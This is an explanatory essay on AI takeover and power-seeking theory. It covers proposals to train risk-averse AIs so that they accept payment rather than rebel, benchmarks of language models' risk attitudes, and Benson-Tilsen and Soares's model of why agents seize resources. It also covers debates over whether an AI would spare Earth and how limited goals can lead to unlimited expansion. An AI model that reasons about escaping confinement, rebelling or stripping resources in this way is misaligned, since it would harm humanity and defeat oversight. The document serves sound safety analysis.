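In the 2011 abstract for his talk *Risk-averse preferences as AGI safety technique*, Carl Shulman argued that all but a narrow class of utility functions produce risk aversion about resources. A risk-averse agent prefers a guaranteed amount to a gamble with the same average, as does any agent whose utility has diminishing returns. Shulman thought risk aversion could make conflict between people and AI less likely, because an AI unsure of winning would rather accept a credible offer of cooperation than fight.

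Salamon gives the example of an AI confined to a computer. If it tries to escape, it has an 80% chance of taking over the universe and a 20% chance that its makers catch it and shut it down. They offer it a small reward for cooperating. She thinks most people would make a choice similar to taking the reward, even if taking it might look absurd. They would choose a happy life for certain over a 10% chance of a superhuman existence lasting a googol (10¹⁰⁰) years. Two parties with preferences like these would both prefer a guaranteed half of the universe to flipping a coin for all of it.

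The claim that most goals produce this caution is harder to assess. It seems right for goals that a modest amount of matter can satisfy. But the narrow class of exceptions includes the standard paperclip maximiser and any other agent that wants as much as possible of something it can keep making using the same amount of resources for each unit. Nobody knows how common such goals would be among AIs people actually train.

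*Risk-Averse AIs* (Elliott Thornley and Will MacAskill, 2026) proposes training AIs to be risk-averse so that developers don't have to rely on risk aversion arising naturally. It recommends the exponential formula, which economists call constant absolute risk aversion (CARA). With R in dollars and α = 0.01, the AI's first few hundred dollars give it most of the utility it could ever have.

Suppose this AI thinks a rebellion would succeed with probability *p* and leave it with nothing otherwise, and that people would honour an offer of *x* dollars with probability *q*. Success is worth almost exactly 1, however much it wins. The AI therefore cooperates if *q* × (1 − e^(−α*x*)) is greater than *p*, which means

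*x* > −(1/α) × log(1 − *p*/*q*)

Thornley and MacAskill calculate that about $394 would be enough for an AI with a 50% chance of rebelling successfully (*p*) and 51% confidence that it would be paid (*q*). That is roughly ten cents a day as a wage if the AI discounts future money by 10% a year. If the AI were 60% confident of payment, about $180 would be enough. With the original probabilities, a linear AI would need 98% of everything it could win by rebelling. Even if it were certain of payment, it would need half, which MacAskill puts at $500 trillion if it could win a world economy worth a quadrillion dollars.

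α doesn't have to match its target exactly. With α ten thousand times smaller, the AI is nearly risk-neutral about gambles of a thousand dollars, but an offer of about $3.94 million would still prevent the rebellion. If α is much larger, though, the AI might be so cautious that it would steal $10 with a 99% chance of success rather than do honest work for a 51% chance of $394.

Thornley and MacAskill prefer CARA partly because a CARA agent doesn't become bolder as it gets richer. This holds for the same reason that the agent is indifferent to T. With most kinds of risk aversion, if many copies of a cautious agent each face an independent gamble, they could all prefer a policy of gambling, because the average result may be nearly certain. Copies of a CARA agent wouldn't prefer that policy if each gamble alone makes things worse. The expected value of e^(−α × total) is the product of the expected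 values for the separate gambles, so all of them together make things worse too.

A logarithmic AI that cared about paperclips across a multiverse, and was sure the multiverse existed, would fail this kind of training because it would choose like a linear agent whenever the trainers offered it a gamble. Thornley and MacAskill conjecture that training on real resources also shapes an AI's final goals, leaving only goals that make a well-informed agent cautious about resources. If they are right, such training would rule out some universe-wide goals, but only if the AI wasn't faking its caution.

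### Objections to the proposal

If the AI is more confident of winning than of being paid (*p* is greater than *q*), the formula has no solution and no offer works. Salamon already saw this as a limit on how powerful the AI could be, and Thornley and MacAskill accept that it excludes extremely powerful AIs. They hope to make deals with earlier AIs, which could admit to having the wrong goals or help with research on aligning their successors.

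An AI that is willing to deal may still doubt the offer. Its developers control nearly everything it sees, so it might suspect that a generous contract is a test. Salamon adds that people might break their promise or that society might become too unstable to keep it. Small payments help because developers can make them repeatedly and build a record of honesty.

Critics also ask why anyone who could reliably give an AI a chosen attitude to risk wouldn't give it good goals instead. The best answer is that caution is easier to train. A trainer can calculate which gamble a CARA agent should choose, but may be unable to tell whether a million lines of code follow an instruction faithfully. Many different goals and degrees of caution would also be good enough. Neither point is a reason to think that caution trained on gambles worth a few dollars will carry over to a chance of ruling the world.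 An AI that already wanted to rebel might also fake caution until it had that chance.

Caution can also make an AI dangerous. A CARA agent with α = 0.01 per paperclip, which likes blue paperclips and hates red ones, would give up an almost certain gain of a huge number of blue paperclips to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red ones. Thornley and MacAskill point out that a similar AI that cared only about human welfare might try to drive humanity extinct to remove a tiny risk of something worse. They advise against giving a CARA agent the goal of maximising welfare without constraints.

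Other critics doubt that such an AI would be useful, since anything running a company worth trillions of dollars has to take risks with large sums. Thornley and MacAskill compare the AI to a hedge fund trader, who may be careful with personal savings while a bonus scheme encourages bolder bets with the fund's money. The comparison works best when employers can judge the results, which is difficult for tasks such as safety research.

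### How current models handle risk

Experiments on language models give some idea of where training would start. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between a sure number of tokens and a gamble with an even chance of 20 tokens or none, which pays 10 on average. They varied the sure amount to find where each model switched between the two. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 switched at 7.57, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49, which the paper treats as perfect neutrality. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that newer models increasingly just calculate the average payoff. Two of Anthropic's models were exceptions. Claude Opus 5 was more cautious, especially when choosing for a person, and Opus 5.5 often refused to choose.

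The models were also more risk-averse at higher stakes. Mikaelson and colleagues offered them 50/50 gambles that paid either half or one and a half times an average amount, which ranged from $10 to $10 million. GPT-5.6 was neutral at $10, but at $10 million it would accept a certain payment about 8% below the average instead of the gamble. That discount rose from about 5% to 15% for Opus 5, and from 10% to 24% for Claude Sonnet 5. This is the direction Thornley and MacAskill want, but the models are still far less risk-averse than their example of a CARA agent with α = 0.01. At the highest stakes, Sonnet 5 valued the gamble at about $7.6 million, while the CARA agent would value it at about $5,000,069, barely more than the worst possible outcome.

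The bets were hypothetical and always had even odds, so they provide little evidence about attitudes to small chances of enormous prizes. They also don't distinguish a dislike of risk from having little use for more money.

Ordinary safety training may already make models more cautious. *AI as Decision-Maker* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2025), a study of 50 models, found that tuning for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty increased risk aversion. A 10% rise in a model's ethics score was associated with a 2–8% fall in its appetite for risk.

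Researchers have also tried to train risk aversion directly. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) used several methods to make Qwen3-8B, a small model, cautious about low-stakes gambles. Thornley, who worked on both projects, and MacAskill report that the caution carried over substantially, but imperfectly, to astronomical stakes.

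In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) instead wrote a description of a risk-averse character and trained four models to behave as if they were always given that description. When the format of the questions changed, the best versions of two Qwen models made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time on average, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained directly on the original questions. On two Gemma models, the older methods did as well or better, and the larger Gemma model became too cautious to accept good bets. All four models also became more likely to prefer immediate rewards.

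These results make it plausible that developers can teach a model to *answer* cautiously across a wide range of questions. But none of the models had a real opportunity to seize power, and nobody can safely give them one as a test.

### Trading small universes for large ones

Differences in how utility grows with resources also create opportunities for trade within a single mind. In his 2014 blog post *Is the potential astronomical waste in our universe too small to care*, Wei Dai considers someone who is unsure both which moral theory is right and how much computation the universe can support. "Astronomical waste" is the value lost if the stars' resources go unused. Dai uses a model by Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord in which a person imagines a parliament with delegates for each moral theory they take seriously.

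One delegate might be a total utilitarian, who wants the greatest possible sum of wellbeing. Another might care about things that don't grow with the universe, such as a comfortable life for people alive now. Suppose each has half the votes, and the universe is equally likely to contain one usable galaxy or a million. The utilitarian could trade all its votes in the small universe for one extra percentage point of the votes in the large one. On average, it would give up a quarter of a galaxy and gain 5,000 galaxies. The other delegate would give up one percentage point in the large universe and gain fifty in the small one, so both should agree to the trade.

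If the universe then turns out to be small, the utilitarian has no votes left. A person bound by the deal would largely stop caring about astronomical waste, even though a galaxy still holds enormous resources by everyday standards. Dai questions whether such deals are appropriate. It is also unclear why anyone should honour a bargain that the parts of their mind never made. But two separate agents could make the same trade in advance, and a linear paperclip maximiser would have the same reason to accept it as the utilitarian. This reasoning also gives such an agent a motive to seek influence over universes larger than its own.

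The trade depends on the utilitarian's utility continuing to rise as it gains resources. If its utility levelled off after one galaxy, a million galaxies would be worth at most twice as much to it as one, and it would have little reason to sell its influence in the small universe.

### Infinite totals

If the larger universe is infinite and contains infinitely many paperclips, making more does not increase the total, and subtracting one infinite total from another gives no definite answer. Suppose an action adds one paperclip in each of infinitely many worlds and removes one in each of infinitely many others. Pairing each gain with one loss gives a total change of zero, but pairing every two gains with one loss gives an infinite gain, even though the worlds are the same.

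Any positive probability multiplied by infinity is still infinity, so a linear agent would score a 99% chance of infinitely many paperclips no higher than a one-in-a-trillion chance. Curved utility also fails to distinguish between options if it applies to a total that is already infinite. The logarithmic agent's gain, *x*/T, approaches zero as T grows without limit, and the bounded agent already has maximum utility.

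In *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, Sandberg and Manheim (2021) argue that real decisions never involve infinite value. The speed of light limits how much matter anyone can reach, and a finite amount of matter can store only a finite amount of information. They estimate that the part of the galaxy anyone could reach within 100,000 years could hold at most about 10¹³⁴ bits. A physical mind can also distinguish only finitely many levels of value.

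Their argument assumes a single universe that obeys physics roughly as scientists now understand it, but they don't claim that the alternatives have zero probability. Even the slightest doubt about the physics would make infinite payoffs dominate a linear agent's calculations. An agent with bounded utility over its own contribution could have the same doubt and act almost as before, because even an infinite payoff would have a utility of no more than 1.

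## Why an agent takes resources from places it does not value

An agent that counts only the paperclips within ten light years of the Sun does not value what happens in the Andromeda galaxy for its own sake, but it might still want Andromeda's iron to make paperclips within that region. Whether it would fetch the iron depends on how many resources the trip would use and how many it would bring back. A small mathematical model makes this condition exact.

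Benson-Tilsen and Soares built the model in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016) to test the claim that agents with very different goals would all try to acquire resources. Both worked with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. They admit that the theorems are not difficult and will seem trivial to anyone who already finds the claim obvious. But the model separates valuing a place from wanting what is in it, so we can see which assumptions lead to the conclusion.

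### Regions, actions and resources

The model divides the universe into *n* regions. Each region *i* is in some state *s*ᵢ, and time passes in steps. At each step the agent chooses an action for every region, and each region's next state depends only on its own current state and the action chosen for it.

The agent also has a pool of resources, which it divides among the regions at each step. What it can do in a region depends on what it has allocated there, so it can't mine in a region without allocating a drill to it. After each step, it gets back resources from each region, which may be more or less than it put in. Anything it didn't allocate carries over unchanged.

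Technology counts as a resource, along with matter and energy, because it lets the agent turn some resources into others. Benson-Tilsen and Soares model space travel by assuming that the agent's actions in a distant region have no effect until the agent has obtained and used the resources needed to get there.

The agent's utility is a sum with one term for each region:

U(*s*) = U₁(*s*₁) + U₂(*s*₂) + … + Uₙ(*s*ₙ)

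Only the final state counts toward the total. A strategy is a complete list of actions and allocations, and from the strategies it could carry out, the agent picks one that leads to the highest total. If several are tied, which one it picks is unspecified.

An agent is indifferent to region *i* if Uᵢ has the same value in every state. For the agent that counts paperclips near the Sun, the Andromeda term is the same whether the galaxy's stars are intact or dismantled. Since regions affect one another only through the agent's resources, this agent's only possible reason to act in Andromeda is to get resources for use elsewhere.

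### Cheap lunches and free lunches

Suppose the agent is indifferent to a moon that contains iron. It allocates resources R to the moon, acts, and gets back R′. The action is a *null action* if everything in R′ was already in R. Painting the moon blue is a null action, and so is crashing a robot into it. Mining is non-null if the agent gets any ore back.

An action preserves resources if R′ includes everything in R. A *cheap lunch* is a plan for one region in which every action preserves resources and at least one also yields something new. For example, the agent might send a mining robot to the moon and get back the robot and some ore. A *free lunch* is a cheap lunch that needs no resources, such as collecting ore without equipment.

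A cheap lunch is compatible with the agent's plans for other regions if it uses only resources that those plans leave free. For example, mining the moon is not compatible if the agent needs its only mining robot somewhere else.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares intend "cheap lunches" to include investments such as solar panels, which take a lot of energy to make but later return more. But their definition requires every time step to return everything that went into it, so a solar panel qualifies only if one time step is long enough to build the panel and recover the energy. An expedition to another galaxy would not qualify, because it would use up its fuel long before anything came back. The main result does not depend on this part of the definition.

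### The three theorems

The best strategy might be far too complicated for anyone to work out, but the theorems describe features of optimal strategies without requiring us to find one. Similarly, a beginner can predict that a strong chess program will win without predicting its moves.

Under Theorem 1, an agent *might* act in a region to which it is indifferent. Suppose the agent is indifferent to region *i*, *b* is an optimal strategy, and *c* is a cheap lunch in region *i* that is compatible with *b*. Then at least one optimal strategy includes a non-null action in region *i*.

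To prove this, suppose *b* includes only null actions there (otherwise there is nothing to prove). Replace them with *c*. The agent never has fewer resources than before, so it can carry out the rest of *b* as planned. Every other region ends in the same state, and the agent doesn't care about the state of region *i*, so

U(*b* with *c* in region *i*) = U(*b*)

and the new strategy is also optimal. An agent that already has all the iron it can use might therefore mine the moon or leave it alone. A free lunch is compatible with every strategy, so if there is one on the moon, no indifferent agent has a reason to refuse it.

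Theorem 2 concerns what the agent *will* do. Let *u* be the highest utility it can get from all the other regions without taking any resources from region *i*. Let *v* be the utility it can get from them with the help of resources from a compatible cheap lunch in region *i*. If the agent is indifferent to region *i* and

*v* > *u*

then every optimal strategy includes a non-null action in region *i*. The proof is one comparison. Region *i* adds some constant *k* to the agent's utility whatever happens there. Taking the resources yields *v* + *k*, and leaving them yields at most *u* + *k*.

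Theorem 3 covers an agent that cares about the region. Let Δ be the difference in utility between the best and worst states that region *i* could be in. Every optimal strategy still includes a non-null action there if

*v* > *u* + Δ

The proof compares the worst result of taking the resources with the best result of leaving them. If taking them ruins the region completely, the agent gets *v* + min Uᵢ. If leaving them keeps the region perfect, the agent gets at most *u* + max Uᵢ, which equals *u* + Δ + min Uᵢ. The agent still does better by taking the resources.

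If *v* is not greater than *u* + Δ, Theorem 3 implies nothing. The agent might leave the region alone, or it might take resources in a way that does little harm to what it values there.

The theorems guarantee only that rational agents take some resources, although Benson-Tilsen and Soares write that such agents "will tend to seize all available resources". An agent that removed one bucket of ore from the moon and never returned would satisfy Theorem 2, and so would an agent that bought the ore from someone living there. In a more abstract treatment, *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the broader claim that artificial agents will pursue power, but doubts that it predicts very much.

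### The Bit Universe

The argument that an agent takes resources from all regions, including those it does not value, comes from a toy example called the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of *m* bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which gives it one unit of energy and permanently turns the bit into an X. It can also spend one unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1, or the reverse. In each step it can make only one change of each kind per region, but it has unlimited steps. Its utility is the number of 1s, weighted by region. Burning a bit yields energy and requires no resources, so every unburned bit is a "free lunch".

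This worked example uses Benson-Tilsen and Soares's rules, but the numbers are not theirs. Suppose the agent starts with no energy and a home region of ten bits, all 0s, where each 1 would be worth 1. If there are no other regions, it has to burn some of its bits to change the others. The best it can do is burn five, which gives it enough energy to turn the remaining five into 1s. Burning four would give it energy for only four changes, and burning six would leave only four bits to change.

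A second, far region also has ten bits, but its weight is zero. The agent can burn all ten far bits to turn every home bit into a 1, so it ends with ten 1s. Here *u* = 5 and *v* = 10, so Theorem 2 applies.

At home, this agent gets one 1 from each pair of bits, because it burns one to change the other. With two units of energy from far bits, it could change both, raising its total from five to six. A single far bit would add nothing, because the agent couldn't do anything useful with the odd unit. For this reason, Benson-Tilsen and Soares's general result is that if the regions the agent values contain at least *m* 0s between them, it burns either every bit in an unvalued region or all but one.

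### When the agent cares a little

Suppose instead that the ten far bits are already 1s, and that each is worth *w* to the agent. If it burns them all, it ends with ten 1s at home and nothing in the far region, for a total of 10. If it spares them all, it ends with five 1s at home and ten in the far region, for a total of 5 + 10*w*. It therefore burns them if

10 > 5 + 10*w*

which means that *w* is less than 0.5.

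| Value of each far 1 (*w*) | Total if it burns all ten | Total if it spares all ten | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Burns them |
| 0.4 | 10 | 9 | Burns them |
| 0.5 | 10 | 10 | Either |
| 0.6 | 10 | 11 | Spares them |
| 1 | 10 | 15 | Spares them |

Burning only some of the far bits is never better than the better of these two options. Each pair of far bits the agent burns adds one 1 at home and loses 2*w* of value in the far region, so if burning one pair is worthwhile, burning all five is too. Theorem 3 gives the same threshold, because the far region's best and worst states differ in value by 10*w*.

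An agent can therefore care about a place and still take all its resources. At *w* = 0.4, the agent values a distant resource almost half as much as one at home, but it burns all the distant ones.

The result is even worse for the far region if its bits start as 0s. There are then twenty 0s, and the agent can turn at most ten of them into 1s, because each change requires burning another bit. It chooses the ten that are worth most. If *w* = 0.9, those are the home bits, and it burns the whole far region to change them. If the far bits had started as 1s, it would have spared all of them at this weight. The agent strips the far region even though Theorem 3 does not apply here, since 10 is less than 5 + 9.

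In one of the paper's examples, an agent needs to burn one bit and can choose between a 1 in a region it values slightly and a 0 in a region it values more. It burns the 0, because that destroys nothing it values. Likewise, an agent might care a great deal about having paperclips in Andromeda and for that reason place no value on Andromeda as it is today.

If each far 1 is worth 1.2, the agent does the opposite. It burns all its bits at home and uses the energy to turn the far bits into 1s, for a total value of 12, even though home gets nothing in return.

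Benson-Tilsen and Soares consider what this would mean for people living in one of the regions. If the agent doesn't value that region, it burns nearly everything there. If it does, it turns many of the bits into 1s and burns the rest, leaving at most a single 0. Neither outcome is likely to be what the inhabitants want. Thorstad (2024) objects in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that the agent's designers could give the human region a large weight, and resources would flow into it. But a large weight would help the inhabitants only if the agent was counting something good for them.

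### When a remote place is worth the trip

The same reasoning gives a condition for any remote place. Suppose an expedition uses up C units of resources and G units come back in a form the agent can use. Let λ be the utility the agent gets from one more unit of resources elsewhere, and let ΔU be the change in the value it places on the remote region itself. If the expedition is small compared with everything the agent owns, λ stays roughly constant, and the expedition is worthwhile when

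λ(G − C) + ΔU > 0

For an agent indifferent to the region, ΔU is zero. If it still has some use for resources, the condition becomes G > C, meaning that it must get back more usable resources than it uses to get them. MIRI's *New paper*, a short announcement of the work, includes a similar condition, that the usefulness of the resources must outweigh what it takes to extract them.

This condition covers long expeditions, even though they aren't cheap lunches. The proof of Theorem 2 requires a plan that the agent can carry out and that produces more utility elsewhere than the agent could get otherwise. The proof works whether the agent recovers the resources it uses at every step or only at the end.

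Suppose the expedition uses 100 tons of steel. The agent that counts only paperclips near the Sun will send it if more than 100 tons of usable metal will come back. If the agent is unsure how much will come back and its utility is linear in metal, the *expected* return has to be more than 100 tons. The agent that counts paperclips anywhere can send the expedition even if nothing comes back, as long as the expedition makes more paperclips from iron at its destination than the 100 tons would have made at home. For an agent that values the galaxy as it is, ΔU is negative if mining would spoil the galaxy, so the agent needs a surplus large enough to make up for the damage.

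For an indifferent agent, resources "come back" if they eventually contribute to something it values, even if they never return to its starting point. Iron from one galaxy could build probes for the next, which could build more probes, and so on. But the agent that wants paperclips near the Sun would gain nothing from an endlessly growing fleet that never sent anything home. Knowledge also counts as a resource if the agent can use it. If the agent could learn a better way to make steel by observing a distant star through a telescope, the star would be useful even if no material came back. Moving energy or metal between galaxies is much harder, and the resources this takes can determine whether G exceeds C.

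For a universe that the agent cannot reach, G and ΔU are both zero, so spending resources on it is a pure loss if the agent considers only the effects of its actions.

### Wouldn't an AI just leave us alone?

*AI's Will Save Us All* (Tipler, 2015) takes a more hopeful view of an AI's interest in space. Tipler, a physicist at Tulane University, argues that people have no reason to fear AI because the two would not compete. People can live only in a thin layer of air around one small planet, while AIs could live almost anywhere. He expects AIs to leave the Earth and "never look back", and compares the Earth to the East African Rift Valley, where humans originated and which almost all of them later left.

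Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that an AI can take both the asteroids and the Earth, so abundant resources elsewhere are not enough to protect the Earth. To show that an indifferent AI would leave the planet alone, Tipler would have to show that stripping it uses more resources than it yields, which they find implausible. A square metre of land receives about 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day, and its plants and other living things contain about 10⁸ joules of chemical energy on average, or about ten days of sunlight. People already make a profit from these resources with fairly simple tools.

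Extra resources elsewhere protect a place only if they leave the agent with no use for more. Suppose the agent in the Bit Universe also has a third region, with ten bits it doesn't value at all. Burning them gives it enough energy to turn all ten home bits into 1s, so it has no use for the far region's energy. If it gives the far region even a tiny weight, it will then spare any 1s there. But if the home region has a thousand 0s instead of ten, the agent can still use more energy after burning the third region, and each far bit is again worth half a 1 to it. A paperclip maximiser would be far from running out of uses for resources even if it owned the whole solar system.

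Soares later repeated the argument in *But why would the AI kill us?*, an essay about an AI that is completely indifferent to people. He adds that the AI could destroy life on Earth without using the Earth's resources. If it built a shell around the Sun to collect all the sunlight, the Earth would freeze. The model leaves out this danger because the agent's actions in one region of the model never directly affect another.

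In a comment on the essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that an indifferent AI might kill people, but he guessed that killing humanity would increase its resources by only between one part in a trillion and one part in a billion. Keeping the Earth habitable might delay its expansion by about a month, which would also make little difference to its resources in the long run. Even a very weak preference for or against people could therefore determine what it did. Christiano pointed out that human societies spend far more than a trillionth of their resources on things like protecting the environment and avoiding harm to people they mostly don't care about.

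In Theorem 3, *v* − *u* might be only a billionth of the utility the AI could get from everything else it owned, and the theorem would stop applying once Δ exceeded that amount. This seriously limits the model's relevance to the Earth, but it doesn't make the Earth safe. Soares thinks that getting an AI to care about people even slightly, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as giving it good goals. He also suspects that an AI that cared a little about something like humanity might replace people with a version it preferred. The agent that values far 1s at 0.9 is a crude example of this problem, since it cares about the region but not about preserving what is already there.

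In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky (2024) calculates that Earth covers about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the sky as seen from the Sun, so an AI that left a gap for Earth's sunlight would give up that fraction of the Sun's energy. This is like asking a man with $170 billion for $77. He could easily afford it, but we shouldn't expect him to pay unless he wants to. Christiano and Yudkowsky both think the answer depends on what the AI wants, but Christiano is much less confident that it would not care about us at all.

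Neither argument fully answers Tipler, who also claims that AIs will be peaceful by nature because science depends on the free exchange of ideas. This claim is about what AIs would value, so a theorem about agents indifferent to the human region can't refute it.

Others have suggested that AIs would leave people alone because trade is profitable. The model includes trade as one way to get resources from a region. The agent will trade if that yields more than its other options, and use force if that yields more. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think trade would be the better option only while the AI was not much more powerful than humanity as a whole. Yudkowsky adds that even a profitable trading partner may be worth less than the land and sunlight it uses. For example, horses could still pull carts after people had cars, but their work was not always worth the cost of feeding them.

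### What the model assumes

The agent in the model is a perfect optimiser that knows exactly what each action will do and finds the best strategy, however long the search would take. No real machine could do this. Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that a powerful system which only approximates such an agent would probably take resources from the same regions if it could work out how, but concede that their model can't predict when a limited system would start to behave this way.

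The model also assumes finitely many regions, states, actions and resources, which guarantees that a best strategy exists. If the agent could always add one more paperclip, there might be a better strategy for every strategy, and statements about "all optimal strategies" would not apply to any strategy. The list of regions is fixed from the start, so the model cannot directly represent an agent that creates a universe.

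The model assumes that regions are independent of one another, both in how they change and in how much the agent values them. Real places have no sharp boundaries, and pollution, heat and shadows cross between them, so they don't change independently. The goal of having at least one paperclip *somewhere* would violate the assumption about value, because a paperclip in one region matters less to the agent if another region already has one.

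The agent's utility depends only on the final state, so how long anything lasts and what happens along the way don't matter to it. An agent that values a city could take it apart for materials and rebuild it before the last step without losing any utility. Valuing paperclips according to how long they last would require a different utility function.

The model places the agent outside the regions, as if it had no body that could break down. Neyer (2022), in *Questions about "formalizing instrumental goals"*, argues that this is a problem when combined with two of the model's other simplifications, perfect knowledge and stored resources that never decay. A real AI would depend on chips, cables and power stations that it only partly understood, and it might destroy something it needed by mistake. Neyer thinks it would therefore be gentle with everything around it, including people. He had worked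 on data-centre reliability at Google, where it was very hard to get a robot to reconnect optical cables reliably.

This is a good reason to think an AI that still depended on people would not take whatever it could. In the model's terms, if it took resources from the human region, it would lose the repairs and spare parts that people provide, so C could easily be greater than G. But the AI could work to end its dependence. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, replied that Neyer's argument gives an AI a reason not to kill people suddenly, but no reason not to replace them gradually with machines.

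Finally, the model includes no rivals that plan and respond. Other agents can appear only as part of a region's predictable behaviour. Rivals could protect a place, for instance by defending it and making it harder to take, but they could also make it more attractive. Being a few days faster hardly changes how much a single AI can eventually get, but in a war between AIs it might decide who gets most of the resources. For this reason, Christiano thought that conflict between powerful AIs was the most likely cause of human extinction after an AI takeover.

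## Whether limited goals lead to unlimited expansion

A paperclip maximiser can always use another galaxy to make more paperclips. Most jobs people give machines are much smaller, such as filling an order or looking after a building, and we might expect an agent with a small goal to finish its work and stop.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that an AI with a limited goal might keep expanding. He used the term "infrastructure profusion" for an AI turning most of the available resources into infrastructure for its goal, at people's expense. According to *Superintelligence 12*, an online summary of the chapter, even goals that seem limited could lead to this. Suppose an agent only wants to make ten paperclips and appears to have made them. It would still value trying to become more certain that there are ten over doing nothing.

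### A million paperclips

An agent might want a warehouse to hold exactly one million paperclips. Its utility is 1 if the warehouse ends up with that number and 0 otherwise, so its expected utility equals its probability of success. A million one-gram paperclips require only one metric ton of steel.

When the agent finishes, it is 99.9% sure that the number is right. Counting again would let it correct a mistake. If a recount would catch nine out of ten possible mistakes, it would raise the probability of success to 99.99%, a gain of 0.0009. Nothing in the agent's utility function weighs against this gain, so the agent would turn a planet into counting machines if that were the only way to get it. It could then try to reach 99.999%.

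A small price on resources changes the result. Let S be 1 for success and 0 for failure, and let R be the number of tons of steel the agent uses:

U = S − 0.000001 × R

The penalty for using a ton of steel in the paperclips is only a millionth of the value of success, so the agent will still make them. But it will now use only a limited amount of steel on checking.

| Improvement in certainty | Gain in expected utility | Most steel worth using |
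|---|---|---|
| 99.9% to 99.99% | 0.0009 | 900 tons |
| 99.99% to 99.999% | 0.00009 | 90 tons |
| 99.999% to 99.9999% | 0.000009 | 9 tons |

At 99.9% confidence, the agent's remaining doubt is only 0.001, so any number of further checks can together justify using at most 1,000 tons. But the penalty per ton must be large enough to matter. If it were 10⁻³⁰, the first improvement in the table would still justify using almost half the mass of the Sun.

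Even if the agent faces no penalty for checking, more checking is only worthwhile if it does more good than harm. If seizing a steelworks to build counting machines carried a 0.1% chance that people would respond by melting down the paperclips, the agent's expected loss would be more than 0.0009. Some doubts also don't shrink as the agent gets more matter. For example, a second galaxy of counting machines may not help it tell whether its memory is faulty or whether it has misunderstood what a paperclip is. Bostrom's argument gives the agent a reason to keep expanding, but it doesn't show that every additional galaxy would be useful.

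The argument also assumes that anything that makes success more likely promotes the goal. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin points out that convergence arguments need an account of what it means to promote a goal, and doubts that existing accounts support dangerous convergence.

The wording of the quota also matters. If the goal were for exactly one million paperclips to exist *anywhere*, the agent would have to destroy most of the world's paperclips and stop anyone from making more. It would also have a reason to search other galaxies for civilisations that use paperclips. A goal of having *at least* a million in the warehouse is much safer, because the agent can allow for miscounting by adding a few thousand extra, which takes only a few kilograms of steel.

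If the paperclips have to last, the agent also needs to protect them from rust and from people who want the steel. If their location didn't matter to the agent, it could keep a spare million at each of several stars. With ten stores, each with an independent 1% chance of being destroyed, the chance of losing them all would be 10⁻²⁰. A small expansion would therefore make the paperclips nearly as safe as a huge one, but an agent with no other use for its resources would still build an eleventh store to reduce the risk further.

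### A million paperclips by Friday

The agent might instead have a deadline five days away. It wants the warehouse to hold the paperclips at noon on Friday, and it doesn't care what happens afterwards. Light travels about 130 billion kilometres in five days, which is only about 0.3% of the way to the nearest star. No probe could reach another star in time, and no threat from more than five light-days away could arrive by Friday. This agent therefore has no reason to send anything to another star, even if gathering resources takes no effort.

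An agent with only five days to act could still do a lot of damage on Earth, but time pressure can make gathering power a bad plan. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or developing new technology would only delay the delivery.

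A deadline works less well once it has passed. The agent doesn't care what happens after the deadline, so it has no reason to switch off any machines that it built in a hurry and left running. It also can't be certain that it is past noon on Friday, because someone may have tampered with its clock. Even if it thinks there is only a one in a billion chance that the deadline hasn't passed, its actions matter only in that case, so it would keep guarding and recounting the paperclips unless its goal gave it a reason to stop.

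Many useful jobs also take longer than a week. A deadline a thousand years away would leave time to reach a great many stars.

### One building

An agent that cares only about a particular cathedral has a goal with a very short reach, since events elsewhere matter to it only if they affect the cathedral. But if it wants the cathedral to stand for as long as possible, it has more reason to act elsewhere the further ahead it plans. If we ignore the expansion of space, anything that damages the building within *T* years must start within *T* light years of it. Over a million years, that region includes the whole Milky Way.

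At first, the threats to the cathedral would be fires, wars and property developers. In roughly a billion years, the Sun will probably be bright enough to boil away the oceans. An agent that planned that far ahead might want to move or shade the Earth, which would take far more resources than guarding a building. Making copies of the cathedral wouldn't help if the agent wants to preserve this particular one.

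Caring less about later years would limit an agent's expansion only if using resources meant giving up something else it valued. With a discount of 1% a year, a year of the cathedral's existence a thousand years from now has about 0.004% of the weight of a year today. That is still more than zero, so an agent that gave up nothing by using more resources would use them to protect the cathedral in that distant year.

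Expansion could also put the cathedral at risk. Self-copying probes might develop other goals, or they might provoke a civilisation that would otherwise never have noticed the Earth. The agent might reasonably decide that it was safer to build some telescopes and a good asteroid defence than to expand.

To protect the cathedral for a million years, the agent would also have to keep its goal for that long. Writers on instrumental convergence usually expect agents to guard their goals, but *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require this. If an agent let its concern for the cathedral lapse, it would have no further reason to defend the cathedral.

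### Trying to make the agent stop

One proposal is to build a satisficer, an agent that accepts any plan that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. If it needed only a 99.9% probability of having made a million paperclips, it could make them, count them once and stop. But turning the Moon into counting machines would also meet that threshold, and the rule gives the agent no reason to prefer the modest plan. Its choice may depend on which plan it considers first. It could also build a maximiser to do the job, or turn itself into one, since that would be good enough too. Raising the threshold to 99.9999999% would bring back the original problem, because meeting it might take an enormous amount of checking.

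Another proposal is to penalise the agent for its impact on the world:

U = S − λ × I

The term I measures how far the world differs from some baseline, and λ sets how much that difference matters. If the baseline is the state of the world when the agent started, the agent loses utility whenever anything changes, even if the agent didn't cause the change. It might therefore expand to stop stars from burning their fuel and people from building houses.

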